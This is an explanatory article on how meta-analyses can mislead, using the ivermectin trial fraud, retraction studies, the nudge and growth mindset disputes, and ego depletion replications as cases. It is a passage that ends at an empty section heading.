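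Around that time Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, presented a meta-analysis of the first randomised trials. He reported a risk ratio of 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.35. The risk ratio is the death rate with ivermectin divided by the death rate without it, so 1 means no difference and 0.17 means 83 percent fewer deaths. Paul Sax, a journal editor, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that this was when he had the most hope for the drug, and he invited Hill to submit the work to his journal. By the time the paper came out, newer trials had cut the estimated reduction in deaths to 56 percent. Another team, led by Andrew Bryant, published a risk ratio of 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73).

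Simon Collins of HIV i-Base described a different reading of the evidence by Roman and colleagues, who concluded from a meta-analysis of ten trials that ivermectin did not reduce deaths. Their risk ratio was 0.37 (0.12 to 1.13), almost the same as Bryant's. The two teams disagreed mainly because Roman's interval was wider and crossed 1, and his team treated that non-significant result as showing no effect.

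### The Egyptian trial

The most striking result came from an Egyptian trial led by Ahmed Elgazzar, which his team had posted online without peer review. Two of 200 patients on ivermectin died, versus 24 of 200 in the comparison group.

Jack Lawrence, a student in London, read the paper for a class. He and others found that the raw data did not match its reported results, according to The Rheumatologist. The records of about 80 patients were duplicated, including their initials and typing errors. Some patients were listed as having died before the trial began. Kyle Sheldrick, a medical researcher who also examined the data, told Chemistry World that values were 50 times as likely to end in an eight as in a three. The website withdrew the paper in July 2021, and Elgazzar's side denied the accusations.

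Problems soon emerged in other trials. In a Lebanese trial, the same block of 11 patients appeared repeatedly in the data. According to Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2021), the study's leader said that a file used to train an assistant had been sent for analysis by mistake. His team withdrew the paper but stood by its conclusions. In an Iranian trial, the treatment groups differed noticeably from the start. Sheldrick estimated that about a third of the 18 randomised trials were either fake or not conducted as described.

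### How one trial moves an average

Meta-analysts pool risk ratios on a logarithmic scale and weight each trial by its precision. When deaths are rare, the variance of a trial's result is roughly

variance = 1 / (deaths with the drug) + 1 / (deaths without it)

The number of patients barely affects a trial's weight. For the Egyptian trial, the variance is 1/2 + 1/24 = 0.54, which gives a weight of about 1.8. A trial of 4,000 people with one death in each group would have a weight of only 0.5. Because few patients died in this literature, the Egyptian trial had a relatively large weight. It accounted for 26 of the 49 deaths in the nine treatment trials pooled in *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19* (Cruciani and colleagues, 2021).

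A trial's effect on the average also depends on how far its result is from the others. Hill's team later estimated a risk ratio of 0.96 from the most trustworthy trials, with an interval that implies a combined weight of about 13. If we add the Egyptian trial, it has only 12 percent of the total weight but lowers the pooled ratio to about 0.7, because its risk ratio was 0.08. Random-effects weights, which become more equal when trials disagree, would give it a larger share.

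### Leaving out one study at a time

A leave-one-out analysis recalculates the pooled result once for each study, leaving that study out. If removing one study changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that study.

After the Egyptian trial was withdrawn, *The Guardian* reported the claim that removing it would entirely reverse most of the favourable meta-analyses. Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham (2021) tested this on their own figures in *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection*, a letter to the journal that had published Bryant's analysis. Cruciani and colleagues had already done the same with their figures for severely ill patients.

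| Analysis | With the Egyptian trial | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant: risk ratio for death | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73) | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95) |
| Cruciani: change in death rate among severe cases, in percentage points | −17 (−24 to −10) | −14 (−30 to 2) |

Neither result reversed. The benefit in Bryant's analysis shrank but stayed statistically significant. Cruciani's estimate hardly moved but was no longer significant, mainly because having less data widened the confidence interval. Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham added that the World Health Organization had left the trial out months earlier and still found 81 percent lower odds of death, though it had rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

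So the newspaper's claim was too strong, at least for these two analyses. But a result can pass a leave-one-out test and still be unsound, because the test removes only one study at a time. If three trials like the Egyptian one were pooled with the trustworthy trials, the ratio would be 0.46 (0.29 to 0.73). Leaving out any one of the three would give 0.56 (0.35 to 0.90), which is still significant, so the meta-analysis would pass even though leaving out all three would give 0.96.

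A leave-one-out test also requires the rest of the analysis to stay the same. Another team of ivermectin supporters, led by the physician Pierre Kory, reported that their results held after they removed the Egyptian trial. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they had also added data from three new studies and dropped another old one without saying so.

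### Hill's second analysis

When the news about the Egyptian trial broke, Hill offered to retract his paper. Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021) then published a reworked version, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, which is now also marked as retracted. It left out the Egyptian and Lebanese trials, and its main analysis also excluded trials at high risk of bias, including the Iranian one. The risk ratio for death was now 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42).

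In *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022) then sorted the trials by quality, checking patients' raw data where they could get it. The ratio was 0.08 in the suspect Egyptian trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias. Removing the Egyptian trial alone had not been enough because, although its result was the most extreme, other weak trials also favored ivermectin. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* mentions another ivermectin meta-analysis whose finding of fewer deaths disappeared once two publications were removed.

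An interval from 0.56 to 1.66 is compatible with the drug preventing many deaths or causing them. At this point there was no longer good evidence that ivermectin worked, but nobody had shown that it didn't. Hill's team also chose what to exclude after the results were public, which gives sceptics a reason to question the exclusions. Bryant, Lawrie and Fordham noted that they had also kept in a negative trial from Colombia in which critics had found protocol violations. The demand for equal treatment is fair, but giving some patients the wrong dose is a less serious fault than reporting patients who may not exist.

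### Reading every trial

In November 2021 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed the evidence for precognition, tried to settle the matter in Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* by going one at a time through about 30 studies listed on a pro-ivermectin website. He later wrote that he had judged a few fraudulent and many others badly done, but was left with strong studies on both sides.

Alexander kept 11 studies. The economists Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted on Econlib, describe the pooled result as a 40 percent reduction in deaths, just significant at p = 0.04, though the outcomes Alexander pooled were not all deaths. Alexander still did not recommend ivermectin. He suspected that the remaining benefit came from killing parasitic worms. Steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make one kind of worm infection deadly, and ivermectin kills that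 worm. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19*, a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 3,901 patients, later found lower death rates with ivermectin where the worm is common and no sign of a benefit where it is rare. Regions with more worms differ in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Alexander's critics objected to his choices. The website complained that he was biased against every treatment he labelled unorthodox. Alexandros Marinos, who wrote a long series of replies, accepted in Do Your Own Research's *Ivermectin much less than you needed* that selecting studies is largely subjective and that no meta-analysis matched his own preferences exactly, but he disputed the later steps in Alexander's reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*, Alexander conceded an error about one Israeli trial. Marinos also asked whether this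 literature was unusually fraudulent. Do Your Own Research's *Is Ivermectin Literature Particularly Fraudulent?* gives his count of the studies that the fraud-hunters had flagged as potentially fraudulent, which was two of 20 randomised trials and three of six observational studies. Sheldrick's figure of "about a third" is much higher partly because it includes trials that were real but not run as described.

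Alexander's review assesses a whole literature by critiquing individual studies. He decides whether each trial stays in, and the pooled result depends on those decisions. Readers can see every decision, so someone like Marinos can contest it. But a p-value of 0.04 from 11 hand-picked studies could easily have been above 0.05 if Alexander had changed his mind about one of them. Knowing the results may also have swayed his choices. Preregistered criteria would help prevent that, but the most convincing check is new data.

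### The large trials

Three large trials tested ivermectin in people who were ill at home.

- TOGETHER, in Brazil, compared ivermectin with a placebo in 1,358 patients. In the ivermectin group 14.7 percent went to hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3 percent in the placebo group, a ratio of 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16). There were 21 deaths with ivermectin and 24 with the placebo.
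- ACTIV-6, in the United States, included 1,591 patients. The median time to recovery was 12 days with ivermectin and 13 with a placebo, a difference that chance could explain. A second comparison, with a higher dose and 1,206 patients, gave 11 days in both groups.
- PRINCIPLE, in the United Kingdom, compared 2,157 people on ivermectin with 3,256 on usual care. Those on ivermectin said they had recovered about two days sooner, but this fell short of the benefit that the investigators had defined in advance as meaningful, and hospital admissions and deaths were about equal. There was no placebo, so people knew what they were taking, which could have affected when they reported feeling better.

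Defenders object to these trials too. Marinos calculated in Do Your Own Research's *ACTIV-6 Dosing & Timing* that the average dose in the first ACTIV-6 comparison was about 14 percent lower than advertised, because heavier patients got too little. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the second comparison used a higher dose. Hooper and Henderson argue in *Reconsidering Ivermectin* that the TOGETHER data suggest a benefit for many of the patients, and that the main review finding no benefit was too selective about which trials it included.

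In *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) pooled a broader set of 40 trials with 23,243 participants. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) in hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) in outpatients. Leaving out the eight trials at high risk of bias hardly changed the result for deaths. These figures are close to the 0.96 that Hill's team got from the low-risk trials, which is good evidence that the Hill team's exclusions were reasonable.

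They rule out the huge benefits reported in the early meta-analyses, but not a modest benefit, especially in outpatients, few of whom died. There is much less evidence on prevention. Wang and colleagues found a risk ratio for infection of 0.37 from four trials, but the interval ran from 0.12 to 1.20. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) had rated one of the four prevention trials they found as potentially fraudulent and two as at high risk of bias.

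### Should meta-analysts see the raw data?

A meta-analyst normally works from published totals, and a total such as "24 deaths among 200 patients" doesn't show whether the patients existed. The researchers who ran the largest early trial in Hill's meta-analysis repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. He told Chemistry World that the usual safeguards don't work if people lie in their replies.

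In *Nature Medicine* in 2021, Lawrence, Sheldrick and three colleagues proposed that meta-analysts ask every trial team for individual patient data (an anonymised record for each participant) and check it themselves. If a team cannot or will not provide the data, the researchers recommended treating the trial as being at high risk of bias, leaving it out, or both. Checking individual records makes it easy to find copied patients and impossible dates, which a summary doesn't show.

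One objection is that patient data can be hard to get, because government agencies can be slow to release them and drug companies may regard them as their property. Privacy is also a concern, although Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the proposers say early planning and anonymisation can easily deal with it. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude honest trials whose data are lost or cannot legally be shared, which would introduce a new bias if those trials differ from the rest. A careful forger could presumably also produce a cleaner file than the Egyptian one.

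The amount of work is a harder objection to answer. For every trial in the pool, someone has to obtain the files, make sense of different formats and languages, and check for problems. It would take less work to start with the trials that change the result most, which a leave-one-out analysis identifies, and to check the others if any of those fail.

### How often do retracted trials change the answer?

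Ivermectin is a dramatic example, so it may make meta-analyses look more fragile than they are. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, known as the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much removing retracted trials typically changes a meta-analysis. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials, traced the meta-analyses that had included them, and reran 3,902 of these without the retracted trials. Just copying out the published figures took 60 trained student volunteers, which suggests how much work checking the raw data would be.

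| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results after retracted trials were removed. Typically, one trial was removed, which made up about a sixth of the studies in the meta-analysis. The odds that the direction would change were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more. Earlier estimates vary a lot. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one investigation in which removing the retracted papers made no significant difference, and another in which it altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

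All of the meta-analyses in VITALITY contained a retracted trial, so its figures do not apply to meta-analyses in general. A result can also lose significance simply because the sample is smaller, as in Cruciani's case. But journals can retract only the bad trials that somebody has caught, and any others are still in the pooled data.

Complete reversals may be rarer than the 3.9 percent suggests. Xu and colleagues seem to have counted a meta-analysis as changed in both respects if journals had retracted every trial in it, leaving nothing to pool. Only 218 meta-analyses changed in both respects, and the researchers had found 205 with every trial retracted before they discarded the meta-analyses they could not reproduce.

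Corrections are slow to spread. Thirty-eight percent of the affected reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 percent of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Xu and colleagues traced the most badly affected reviews into 157 clinical guideline documents. One of these, from 2014, described the safety of drugs for nausea after surgery as well established, citing valid meta-analyses. Journals have retracted all eight trials in one such meta-analysis, on whether the anti-nausea drug droperidol causes dizziness.

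## What does an average mean when the studies differ?

When the true effect differs from study to study, a pooled mean averages over whatever mix of treatments, people and outcomes researchers happened to study. It may not describe any one of them, even if every study is honest and well run. The ivermectin trials at least tested one drug against one disease, but many popular claims rest on studies that have much less in common. Examples are the claims that nudges change behaviour and that a growth mindset improves grades. In both cases, meta-analysts working from the same or overlapping studies have reached opposite headline conclusions.

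### The prediction interval

Suppose twenty colleges try the ten-minute walk, each with so many students that chance hardly affects its result. In twelve, the walk has no effect on recall. In the other eight, it raises recall by 0.5 standard deviations, perhaps because their lectures start at eight in the morning and the walk wakes people up. The mean effect is 0.20 standard deviations, but none of the colleges had an effect of that size.

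The twenty effects have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error of the mean is 0.25 / √20, or 0.056, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.31. That is good evidence that the average is above zero. But a twenty-first college wants to know how much walking would help its own students, and for that it needs a prediction interval. This is the range that should contain the true effect in a new setting 95 percent of the time, provided the new setting resembles those already studied:

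prediction interval = mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the between-study variance and SE is the standard error of the mean. The prediction interval runs from −0.30 to 0.70. With few studies, statisticians use a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96. If 2,000 colleges took part in the same proportions, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.19 to 0.21, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.28 to 0.68, because adding colleges doesn't make them more alike.

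The prediction interval is only approximate. The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, but in this example they fall into two clusters. As a result, the interval includes harmful effects, even though walking never does harm in this example.

The twenty-first college could ask whether walking works on average, whether it ever works, or where it works. Walking works slightly on average and rather well in eight colleges, but the mean doesn't show which eight. Finding out would require comparing colleges with early and late lectures, preferably in an analysis planned in advance. The mean also depends on the mix of colleges. If fifteen of the twenty had early lectures, it would be 0.375, even though the effect of walking in each kind of college would be the same as before.

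Prediction intervals can be very wide. In *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis of prompts for clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment, the prompts multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17 on average, with a confidence interval from 2.77 to 6.26. The prediction interval ran from 0.37 to 46.74. Although the average effect was clearly positive, a hospital adopting such a prompt could therefore see anything from much lower odds of a conversation to much higher ones.

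### One set of nudges, several averages

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything or paying them. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, sending a reminder, or telling households how much energy their neighbours use. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in 2008, and governments set up "nudge units" to apply it.

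In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behaviour, people and places. They also reported a prediction interval from −0.48 to 1.39, but not in the abstract.

Two replies followed in the same journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied RoBMA, which averages over many models of publication bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. A public version soon followed in Social Science Space's *Whither Nudge* (2022), which said that nudges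 "may not have any effect on behavior at all".

Neither Maier and colleagues nor Szaszi and colleagues concluded that nudges never work. Maier and colleagues found a Bayes factor close to 1, meaning that the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information, but not for those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. They also wrote that some nudges might work. Szaszi and colleagues said that researchers should stop concentrating on the average and find out when and where nudges have large effects.

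Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* and *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) base their case for looking past the average on how much the true effects seem to vary. The first three columns below give the results of four analyses of the nudge data. The last two columns are calculated from those results, assuming the true effects form a bell curve.

| Analysis | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | True effects above 0.2 | True effects below zero |
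|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 70% | 17% |
| Correction for missing non-significant results | 0.35 | 0.40 | 65% | 19% |
| Correction for missing negative results as well | 0.07 | 0.52 | 40% | 45% |
| RoBMA | 0.04 | 0.3 | 30% | 45% |

The highest average is eleven times the lowest, but even in the most pessimistic analysis, about three in ten nudges have a worthwhile effect. The 45 percent backfire rate in the last column is odd, because 91 percent of the published estimates are positive and only three of the 447 are significantly negative. Under the corrected models, the explanation would be that researchers obtained a great many negative results and didn't publish them.

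Replication Index offers another explanation, which is that few nudges may backfire, most may do almost nothing, and a minority may do a lot. A bell curve is symmetric, so it can't match that lopsided pattern. If a model assumes a bell curve with an average near zero, it implies that about half of nudges backfire, and it then needs a reason why nobody has seen those negative effects. The published data fit both explanations, so the near-zero average comes partly from the assumed curve.

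This is a good reason to doubt that the average is zero, but a weaker reason to believe that many nudges work. The same post reports that the positive half of the fitted curve averages between 0.26 and 0.44. But any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and if the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, that half averages 0.40. Szaszi and colleagues also warn that some of the apparent variation may come from differences in publication bias between studies. Looking at particular nudges is an easier way to settle whether any of them work.

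### The studies behind the number

The behavioural scientists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two of the categories that Mertens and colleagues had used, reminders and food. They published this in *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) on their blog, Data Colada.

The smallest reminder effect came from Danish canteens that labelled a vegetarian meal "dish of the day". Four of 37 students chose it with the label, compared with 7 of 47 without. The researchers had not randomly assigned the students. The largest effect came from a trial of text messages telling 46 teenagers to go to bed on time. The messages made no significant difference overall, but the 20 white teenagers slept longer, and the meta-analysis included only their result.

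For food, the lowest effect was −0.24, from an experiment in which people were less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected that result, so it isn't obvious why it should count as a nudge that backfired. The highest was 3.08, from a study in a cafeteria where people ate more on days when it served bigger portions of pasta. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudging.

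The effect size of 3.08 also shows a problem with measuring effects in standard deviations. Everyone who finished the pasta got the same score, so the standard deviation was tiny, and dividing by it made the effect size huge. For calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80, according to Replication Index. The same cafeteria experiment can therefore enter a meta-analysis with either number, depending on which outcome the meta-analyst uses.

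Simmons and colleagues conclude that such an average is meaningless, which is a stronger criticism than saying that the effects vary. They imagine three structures on a city block, one two storeys high, one two metres high and one twice the height of Taylor Swift. The average height is two, with no variation, but it means nothing because the heights are in different units. A prediction interval doesn't help, because it is valid only if the numbers measure the same kind of thing.

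Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies reported that attempts to correct false beliefs about science were on average unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not significant). Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, found that they had combined two outcomes with opposite signs. Suppose a false article raises people's belief in a quack cure from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and a correction brings it back down to 50. The correction has removed 20 points of false belief and left 20 in place. Counting the points removed as +20 and the points left as −20 gives an average of zero, although the correction undid half of the article's effect. In the real data, corrections removed 0.48 standard deviations of false belief and left 0.39 in place.

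*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) also challenged the null result. Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had combined different research approaches to judge debunking as a whole. That aim is reasonable, but the combined figure cannot show whether a correction changes anyone's mind, though most readers will interpret it that way.

### In defence of averaging

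Some averages are easier to interpret. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) collected every trial run by two large American nudge units, 126 trials covering over 23 million people, so no journal had filtered the results. The nudges raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

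In Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) criticized the second figure. They found that the three largest effects all came from one experiment on organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket, which used the previous week's sales as its control group. The fourth largest came from a researcher whose university had found him guilty of falsifying data. DellaVigna and Linos had recorded the seventh largest as 27 points, but that included the effect of a professional chef's work and large pre-existing differences between the schools.

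In their response to that post, DellaVigna and Linos accepted most of this and then checked the other 15 papers in the top half of their list, of which 14 were valid experiments. Without the bad studies, the academic average fell from 8.7 to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure. The bloggers had started with the largest effects, where errors are most common, and acknowledged that this did not show that most of the studies were invalid.

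DellaVigna and Linos give three reasons for keeping averages. First, an average of the published literature shows what researchers have been reading and may believe. When they asked researchers to predict it, the predictions were close to the inflated published figure. Second, averages help detect publication bias, even if different methods give different estimates of its size. Third, an average over similar studies is itself informative. Nearly all of the government nudges were changes to letters and other messages that agencies send the public, so a city thinking of rewording a letter can take 1.4 points as a reasonable first guess.

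Data Colada recommends reading the studies and thinking about them instead of averaging them. That approach depends on the reader's choices, as Scott Alexander's review of the ivermectin trials did. An average, even a flawed one, at least gives everyone the same result to criticise.

### Where do nudges work?

DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap between 6.4 and 1.4 points to publication bias. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that some of it may instead reflect whom researchers nudged and which outcomes they measured. In 123 trials, effects tended to be smaller when few people would have acted without a nudge, and when the trial used a broad outcome measure.

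Two trials at UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, tested text messages about COVID-19 vaccination. In the first, reminders raised vaccinations at UCLA Health within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points. Counting vaccinations anywhere in California, the gain was 1.0 points after four weeks and 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero, after eight. The messages had mostly changed when and where people got a vaccine they were going to get anyway. That could still be valuable in a pandemic, but it is different from persuading people who would otherwise have refused.

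The type of nudge also seems to matter. Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging meat off the plate in foodservice?*, pooled 78 results from field experiments and found a prediction interval ranging from a 50 percent fall in meat consumption to a 28 percent rise. About 30 percent of the nudges were followed by people eating more meat. Making the meatless dish the default cut consumption by 54 percent on average, while providing information had no detectable effect. Faunalytics cautions in *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* that only 12 of the 78 nudges changed the default, which is too few to say much about what makes such nudges work better.

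An average is more informative when the effects hardly vary. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to get people to act in greener ways without paying them. After correction, the average was zero and the standard deviation of the true effects was only 0.04, which would put most of them within 0.08 of zero. If so, few of these interventions have a substantial effect anywhere. But nearly all the weight in that analysis fell on PET, one of the funnel-plot corrections. Without PET and PEESE, the average benefit was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. Only 11 of the 144 estimates came from interventions that the original reviewers classed as nudges, and the evidence on those was inconclusive under either method.

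Larger syntheses haven't settled the general question. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27 before correction for bias, 0.29 after one type of correction and 0.004 after another. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills. The average was 0.063 after correction, but given the variation they found, about 95 percent of the effects would lie between −0.19 and 0.32.

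The popular claim that "nudges work" is about the average, but it can lead people to assume that the next nudge will work too. The claim is too broad, because a new reminder or leaflet might easily achieve nothing, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which ones will. The popular rebuttal, "nudges don't work", is wrong if it means that they don't ever work, since defaults can have large effects.

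### The growth mindset dispute

A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intelligence. The psychologist Carol Dweck and her colleagues proposed that students who hold this belief achieve more, and researchers have designed short lessons to teach it. In 2023 *Psychological Bulletin* published two meta-analyses of these lessons that seemed to contradict each other.

Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies of growth mindset interventions, with 97,672 students, and found an average effect on academic achievement of 0.05 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The effect was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias. In the six studies they rated highest for quality, it was 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10). Researchers with a financial interest in growth mindset had reported larger effects than those without one. Macnamara and Burgoyne concluded that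 the apparent benefits probably came from poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

Jeni Burnette and colleagues analysed academic results, mental health and social functioning across 53 samples. They focused on students whom researchers expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades, in studies that delivered the lesson properly. For these students the academic effect was 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22), with a prediction interval from −0.08 to 0.35. They concluded that the lessons can help some students, though by widely varying amounts.

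The two sets of numbers are compatible. If a third of students gain 0.14 and the rest gain nothing, the average over everyone is about 0.05. That doesn't prove the gains are real, but it shows how much of the disagreement came from asking different questions. Macnamara and Burgoyne combined the results within each study into one figure and tested possible conditions one at a time, whereas Burnette and colleagues kept the subgroups apart and modelled the differences between them. The teams also judged study quality differently. Macnamara and Burgoyne gave most weight to studies that followed a list of rules for drawing causal conclusions, while Burnette and colleagues paid particular attention to how faithfully a study had delivered the lesson.

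In a commentary, Elizabeth Tipton and colleagues sided with Burnette. They argued that asking only whether an intervention works throws away the most useful information. When they applied Burnette's methods to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data, they found a significant benefit for at-risk students. Macnamara and Burgoyne replied that the commentary illustrated the bias they had described. Tipton and her co-author David Yeager weren't neutral, because they had worked on the best-known study in favour of the lessons. Yeager had also helped to write the nudge reply by Szaszi and colleagues. But the commentary's main point is about arithmetic, so its correctness doesn't depend on who makes it.

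Their critics can fairly answer that searching for subgroups often turns up effects that aren't real, as the bedtime messages suggest. The best protection is to name the subgroup in advance and collect new data. The National Study of Learning Mindsets, which Yeager led and published in 2019, did this. The researchers took a nationally representative sample of about 12,000 American ninth-graders and gave half of them an online lesson lasting less than an hour. The other half received a control lesson about the brain. The researchers had planned in advance to look at lower-achieving students, whose grades rose by 0.10 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. That is about a third of the difference between a B and a B-plus. The gains were larger in schools where other students' attitudes supported taking on challenges.

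That is an experimental answer to the question of where the lessons work, though one study can't settle it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises the later evidence similarly. Average effects are small but larger for students at academic risk, and one synthesis found the average effect negligible after allowing for study quality and bias.

Neither meta-analysis supports the popular claim as people often repeat it, that believing you can get smarter makes students in general do much better at school. The favourable evidence supports a small gain for struggling students in some schools after an hour online. A school full of high achievers has little reason to expect better grades from the same hour.

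## What happened when many laboratories tested the claim that willpower runs out?

Researchers who don't trust a pooled average of old studies can run a multi-lab replication instead. Psychologists have run four such projects on ego depletion, the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs low with use. In three of them, the average effect was a tenth of a standard deviation or less. In the fourth, participants first did a demanding task for 30 to 40 minutes, and the effect was about three times the largest of the other three.

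### One experiment, many laboratories

The organisers of a multi-laboratory test first have to decide what everyone will run. They can copy one published experiment, which makes the project a direct replication. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, instead asked experts on ego depletion to suggest tasks that represented the theory well, then asked the participating laboratories to rate how effective and practical each task would be. The top-rated tasks went into two protocols, and each laboratory ran one of them.

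The team preregistered the hypotheses, the methods, the rules for excluding participants and the conclusions they would draw from different results. Kathleen Vohs recorded videos of mock sessions and held online meetings with the experimenters so that all 36 laboratories would follow the same procedure. The laboratories sent their data to a colleague who had never worked on ego depletion. The colleague merged the files and swapped column labels to disguise the outcome measures. Independent analysts then ran the planned tests before Vohs and her co-leader, Brandon Schmeichel, saw any data. This was sensible because Vohs had defended ego depletion in print.

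The project combines the results in an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis, but nobody picks which ones to include, so publication bias can't inflate the average. The fixed plan also leaves little room for selective analysis. However, all the laboratories use the same few tasks, so one bad task can spoil the whole project, as may have happened in the pen-and-smile replication.

A single laboratory's result can be badly misleading. In the Vohs project, the effects found by the 36 laboratories averaged 0.06 and ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, and chance could explain nearly all of that spread. A laboratory in Rome tested 82 people and found a significant effect of 0.54. If it had run the experiment alone, the result would have looked like a successful replication.

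### Radishes, cookies and 198 tests

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published the flagship study. As *Ego depletion theory in trouble?* (2016) describes it, they left students alone with fresh chocolate chip cookies and a bowl of radishes. Some students could eat only the cookies and others only the radishes. Each student then tried to solve an impossible puzzle. The cookie eaters kept going for 19 minutes on average, about as long as students who had eaten nothing, while the radish eaters gave up after eight. Baumeister argued that resisting the cookies had used up some of their willpower.

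In most later experiments, one group does a first task that takes self-control, the other group does an easier version, and everyone then does the same second task. The idea became famous well beyond psychology. Friese, Loschelder and colleagues (2019) mention in *Is Ego Depletion Real?* that even Barack Obama said he had changed his behaviour because of it.

In 2010 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and two colleagues pooled 198 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, which Baumeister co-wrote, reports that the tests had 10,782 participants and that the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.67. The evidence is less conclusive than these figures suggest, because the tests averaged only about 54 people each. If journals published only the significant positive results, a true effect of 0.10 would look like 0.66 in studies of that size,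 an exaggeration known as the winner's curse.

Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that he and Chatzisarantis had trouble getting the effect in their own laboratory. They saw that many other teams had succeeded, so they did a meta-analysis, which included only published studies.

In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, Carter and McCullough (2014) reanalysed the same data and found strong signs of publication bias. Their corrected estimates were 0.50 with trim and fill, 0.25 with PEESE and −0.10 with PET. They concluded that the effect might be no different from zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) disagreed in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*.

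In 2015 Carter, McCullough and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 116 studies, including unpublished ones. The average effect was 0.43 before correction, but different corrections again gave conflicting results on whether there was any effect. Baumeister and his co-author complained that the analysis left out most of the relevant published work and relied on unpublished studies from a few researchers. Ten graduate students had in fact run 28 percent of the studies. Friese and colleagues replied that graduate students usually have experienced supervisors, but they thought the corrections were too unreliable to show whether the effect was real. By then it was clear that reanalysing the old studies would not settle the question.

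### The first three projects

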